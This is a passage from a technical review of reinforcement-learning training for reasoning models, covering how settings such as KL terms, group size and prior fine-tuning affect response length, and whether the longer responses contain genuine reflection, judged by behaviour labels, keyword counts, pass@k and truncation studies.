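Differences between the two training procedures could explain this. Open-Reasoner-Zero made one update from each batch of responses. Ring-Zero initially made 16 and let a token's probability ratio reach 5 before capping it, to reinforce rare tokens strongly. Without the KL term, the gap between the probabilities computed by its generation and training programs kept widening until the reward crashed. After fine-tuning on shortened responses, the team dropped the term and training remained stable.

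Open-Reasoner-Zero's comparison is therefore more informative about length than Ring-Zero's, which is evidence about stability under an aggressive procedure. In a separate comparison, Hu and colleagues also found that one update per batch gave higher reward and longer responses than several.

The form of the KL term also affects response length. If a KL penalty subtracted from the reward averaged 0.0005 per token, a 1,000-token response would lose 0.5 and a 4,000-token response would lose 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. Ring-Zero instead put its KL term in the loss and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the term slowed change without permanently keeping the model close to the base model's short responses.

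A KL term can also determine the training updates when the reward provides no signal. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* trained the distilled model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, where every advantage was zero. Responses soon fell below 80 tokens. The paper suggests that shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. This may have sustained the decline but can't have started it, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero while the model is identical to its reference.

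### The number of responses per question

SimpleRL-Zoo trained Mistral-Small-24B with different numbers of responses per question. With one or four responses, length grew rapidly without matching gains in accuracy, and training became unstable. Using more responses per question kept length steadier. After 100 steps, the model trained with 32 responses was about six points more accurate than the one trained with eight.

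Larger groups of responses are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. For a question that the model solves 10% of the time, the chance of a mixed group is 34% with four responses, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. However, the comparison doesn't hold computation constant. If the number of questions stayed the same, the run with 32 responses per question generated four times as much text per step as the run with eight.

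Responses grew longer even in the run with a single response per question. Under GRPO's published formula, a lone response's reward always equals its group's mean, so its advantage is zero whether the response is right or wrong. Unless the code handled such groups differently, the correctness reward had no influence on that run.

Eight responses were enough for stable training in most of SimpleRL-Zoo's main runs. *Ring-Zero*'s 104B model learned fastest per step with 32 responses, but fastest in actual time with eight.

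### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a model on short solutions can limit how long its responses later become. SimpleRL-Zoo fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning more accurate than the base model but finished it less accurate and with shorter responses. The effect was stronger with 500 steps of fine-tuning than with 100.

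The team also tried OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset. One pass through it took nearly 800 steps. The table shows the best results within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning steps | GSM8K | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 90.3 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
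| 4,000 | 87.7 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning for 20 steps, on less than 3% of the dataset, lowered accuracy by five points on average. Grade-school accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on the AMC competition fell by more than half after 4,000 steps. This is consistent with fine-tuning making long attempts rare, since they matter most on hard problems and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples.

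The content of the examples probably matters more than fine-tuning itself. Ring-Zero's model improved after fine-tuning on shortened versions of its own solutions, which still contained the methods it had learned through reinforcement learning.

### Which settings amount to reward shaping

A discount below 1 amounts to reward shaping, because it makes a long correct response worth less than a short one. A KL penalty subtracted from the reward is also reward shaping, although its size depends on how unusual each token is as well as on length. A KL term in the loss changes the objective too, but it pushes the model towards text like the reference model's, so it favours short responses only if the reference model writes briefly.

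The GAE parameter doesn't change the objective, but it can act like a length reward or penalty when the value model is wrong. This effect should fade as the value model improves.

The choice of questions, the group size and prior fine-tuning don't change the return for a given response. They affect whether the model ever samples a long correct solution, and whether the group also contains an incorrect response to compare it with. More sampling could eventually make up for a small group or a starting model that rarely makes long attempts. It couldn't remove the preference for short answers that a discount creates, because the model would only learn that preference more precisely.

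Open-Reasoner-Zero's main runs set γ and λ to 1 and used no KL term, so these settings did not implicitly reward length. The growth in response length still depended on the training data. With the same reward, responses were shorter when Hu and colleagues trained on the MATH problems alone.

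## Whether longer responses contain more reasoning

The reward, the loss and other training settings can change how much a model writes, but a token count doesn't show what the added text contains. It could be problem-solving methods that the base model lacked, methods it already had but rarely used, or filler. Researchers have investigated this by examining the text and by measuring how accuracy changes when they shorten or extend it.

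### Why average length misleads

Average response length includes both responses that finish and responses cut off at the token limit. Suppose finished responses average 600 tokens, the limit is 16,000 and the truncation rate is 2%. The average length is then 0.98 × 600 + 0.02 × 16,000, or 908 tokens. If the truncation rate rises to 10%, the average rises to 2,140, even though finished responses still average 600 tokens.

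Truncation rate and the length of responses that finish before the limit distinguish longer reasoning from incoherent text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* uses both measures to separate Mistral-7B, whose added length was largely incoherent, from most other models, which finished over 95% of their responses.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that, with a 512-token limit on GSM8K, 99.0% of responses that stopped naturally were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones. Some of that gap must come from harder questions needing more tokens. With a 128-token limit, though, almost none of the truncated responses contained an answer.

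Stopped length is also biased, because it leaves out responses cut off at the limit, which would have been the longest. If more of a model's serious attempts run past the limit, stopped length can stay flat even as the model attempts more work. With under 5% of responses missing, the error is probably small. The error matters more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a short context window and a high truncation rate, so its flat stopped length is weak evidence that its attempts were no longer growing.

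### Labelling what responses contain

To see what the longer responses contained, *SimpleRL-Zoo* had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, at intervals during training. GPT-4o looked for four behaviours:

- backtracking, or dropping a method after finding an error
- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
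- enumeration, or working through all the cases

The researchers then plotted the share of responses that contained each one.

| Base models | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also grew |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-Small-24B | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold from a low start |
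| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Little change from a high start |
| Mistral-7B | Low throughout |

The most striking change was in Mistral-Small-24B, where the share of responses with verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it doesn't work and tries another possibility. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning limited these behaviors. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, enumeration and verification declined late in the reinforcement learning run.

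The share of responses that contain a check tends to rise with length, even if the model checks its work no more often per token. If every 500-token stretch has a 10% chance of containing a check, a 2,000-token response has a 34% chance of containing at least one. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses became about four times as long, and its labelled behaviours increased by roughly the same factor, so the model may have written more in much the same way.

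Length alone explains Mistral-Small-24B's results less easily. If 1% of 500-token stretches contained a check, a response would need about 34,500 tokens to have an even chance of containing one, but the evaluation capped responses at 16,000 tokens. The way the model works through problems must also have changed.

For Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, the measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts a response that checks its work once the same as one that checks it five times. A model that already verifies in most responses therefore has little room to score higher, and its longer responses could contain more checking that the labels miss. *SimpleRL-Zoo* concludes that these models gain from small increases in thinking time rather than a change in method. The labels are consistent with that conclusion but don't quite establish it.

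GPT-4o's instructions may also have inflated the counts, since they told it to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". The instructions were the same at every checkpoint, so they can't produce a rise in the counts on their own, but longer responses gave GPT-4o more text in which to find such behaviors.

### Counting reflection words

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues used a simpler method, counting a response as reflective if it contained any of five strings: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," or "however,". Throughout the 7B run, correct reflective responses were longer than the average response. Around step 680, reward, average response length and the length of correct reflective responses all jumped. The researchers read responses from before and after that point and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones.

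Hu and colleagues take the extra length of reflective responses as a sign that the model thinks longer to reach correct answers. But a longer text is more likely to contain a reflection word such as "however," whatever its purpose. Suppose half of a model's responses have 500 tokens and half have 2,000, and every 500 tokens have a 10% chance of containing a reflection word. The average response has 1,250 tokens, but responses with a reflection word average about 1,660. If both lengths are equally accurate, correct responses with a reflection word also average about 1,660 tokens, even though reflection has no effect in this example.

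Harder questions can also produce both longer answers and more hesitation. It would be useful to compare responses to the same question and check whether those with reflection are correct more often. The joint rise in overall length and the length of reflective responses near step 680 doesn't show this, because a general increase in length would also lengthen reflective responses.

Keyword counts also miss many reasoning behaviours. During DeepSeek-Math-7B's training, *SimpleRL-Zoo* counted seven words and phrases, including "wait", "recheck" and "however". Their frequency stayed low and nearly flat while the reasoning behaviours that GPT-4o identified rose substantially. In one response the researchers read, the model checks its work without using any of the keywords, by recalculating a dot product and two magnitudes before working out an angle.

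Keyword searches also often count responses as reflective when they are not. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" out of their list because these phrases produced so many false positives. Even this narrower list matched a response that says to increase *k* "and check again", which is just the next step of a search. GPT-4o-mini made the same kind of error when it labelled a response as reflective because the response tried 496 and then 492 while looking for a multiple of 3. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, which removes many false positives but misses checks that contain no keyword.

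### Reflection before training

Liu and colleagues designed their combined count for base models. They gave each model 500 MATH questions and found self-reflection in nearly all the models before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, was one of these models and wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." partway through one response.

This rules out the strongest version of DeepSeek's account, in which reflection appears from nothing during training. It is weaker evidence of how common reflection was before training. A question counted if any of eight responses showed reflection, so a model that reflects in 5% of its responses would score about 34%. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model. For DeepSeek's model, then, the evidence suggests that training made an existing behaviour more frequent. Reflection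 is more likely to be new in Mistral-Small-24B, although "nearly 0%" could still include rare examples that training reinforced.

### Whether reflective responses are more accurate

Liu and colleagues then compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection, a comparison missing from the keyword counts. They sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

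This result is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems, because R1-Zero answers most MATH questions correctly. When the model gets a question right almost every time, reflection can't raise its accuracy, yet the question is still counted as evidence against reflection. The researchers also note that reflection might help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it adds nothing afterwards.

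In a larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and examined over a million responses from successive checkpoints. They used GPT-4o to mark responses in which the model switched strategies partway through. These switches appeared in about 6% of responses across mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and they didn't become more common with training. The table gives the results for MATH-500.

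| Model | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Models probably change strategy more often on hard problems, which would produce a gap even if the shifts were harmless. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the 1.5B model's deficit shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining deficit does not necessarily mean that shifts do harm, because a model has more reason to change strategy in an attempt that is already going badly, and such an attempt might have failed anyway.

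The finding that strategy shifts don't increase with training seems to contradict the Mistral-Small-24B result. But the two projects measured different things, and a model can verify a result without changing strategy. The training in the study of shifts also raised mathematics accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so it may have been too limited to produce new behavior.

### Solving problems in many attempts

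Another approach ignores the text and asks which problems a model can solve at all. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. For a question with a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 8% in eight attempts and 72% in 128, so many attempts can reveal solutions that the model rarely finds.

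*SimpleRL-Zoo*'s main evidence that training improved Mistral-Small-24B's fundamental reasoning is that the trained model stayed ahead of its base model when both were given up to 128 attempts per problem. During training, the model's accuracy with one attempt even passed the base model's accuracy with eight. But 128 attempts would usually miss a solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts, so the result doesn't show that the base model couldn't produce the solutions.

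The strongest contrary evidence comes from tests of the same project's models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the released SimpleRL-Zoo versions of Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not the Mistral model, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the base models scored higher with many. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

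More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the crossover on that benchmark. The base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME questions, picked from 2,048 samples, tended to be long and reflective. The base model could therefore already write the kind of response that training is supposed to produce, although it rarely did.

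They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Under the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the trained version's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical responses. This supports the view that training draws on solutions the base model can already produce, but the test covered only two AIME problems.

Whether the curves cross depends on the model and the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s one Mistral result is an exception, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found others. On AIME, its 7B model fell behind the base model at high *k*, but its 32B model never did. On a synthetic logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pretraining data, training expanded the range of problems both sizes could solve. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings. Yue and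 colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* generally used 1.0. The higher temperature makes responses more varied, so the settings may explain part of their disagreement.

*Ring-Zero* may reconcile the two sides. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept rising. The paper describes this as a "discovery" phase followed by a "sharpening" phase, which is plausible. But the reward also included format, and the token limit rose during the first stage, so some of the early gain may have come from learning to finish and present answers.

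A model may have learned something new even if its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others that it had solved no longer were, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate has about a 40% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts.

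Another limitation of pass@k is that it compares models by number of attempts, regardless of how many tokens each attempt uses. If training makes responses four times as long, 128 attempts by the base model use about as many tokens as 32 by the trained one. Giving both models the same total number of tokens would therefore help the base model. And since training changes both the content and the length of responses, even a clear win for the trained model wouldn't show that it needed the extra tokens.

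### Cutting responses short

Removing text from finished responses tests this more directly. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divided responses at points where the model was especially uncertain about the next token, then removed segments from the end. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, so some of the earlier text did contribute to correct answers.

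Results for code are similar. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) removed about half of each reasoning trace on two programming benchmarks without a significant change in accuracy. It also points out that the model has to write its answer again after a cut, which alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A fair baseline therefore has the model rewrite its answer from the full trace too.

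Much of the removable text comes after the model has reached an answer. In *First Try Matters* (2025), the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

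Earlier checks seem to be more useful. *FoE* (2026) found that models genuinely corrected their own errors in 67.1% of cases within the first solution. In later solutions, they more often left the error alone or changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. So "filler" fits much of the text after an answer, but it is a poor description of reflection in general.

*EntroCut* (2026) reports that suppressing reflection words such as "wait" throughout a response severely reduced accuracy in small reasoning models. This is evidence that such words help the model answer correctly, but the drop isn't a clean measure of how much they help, because suppressing them also forces the model to write text it normally wouldn't.

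Interrupting a model has a similar problem. *Broken Chains* (2026) restricted models to a fraction of their usual tokens on AIME problems. With 10% of its usual tokens, a Grok model solved 83% of the problems, while an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model solved none. A Gemini model did better with no reasoning (67%) than with truncated reasoning (17%). Lower accuracy after a cut can therefore come from stopping mid-argument, as well as from losing useful work.

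Many of these experiments used models that were not trained by zero RL alone, including DeepSeek-R1. The experiments show that long responses often contain removable text, but not how much of the growth in length during a correctness-only run was removable.

Adding text can improve accuracy, at least when the prompt asks for something specific. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had their models answer each question a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. The 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and about twice as many of its answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. All the instructions they tried asked for reconsideration, so the gain could have come from changing the prompt rather than from reconsideration itself. The gains were larger where the model had been more uncertain. Without such an instruction, however, the models in *First Try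 Matters* reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.
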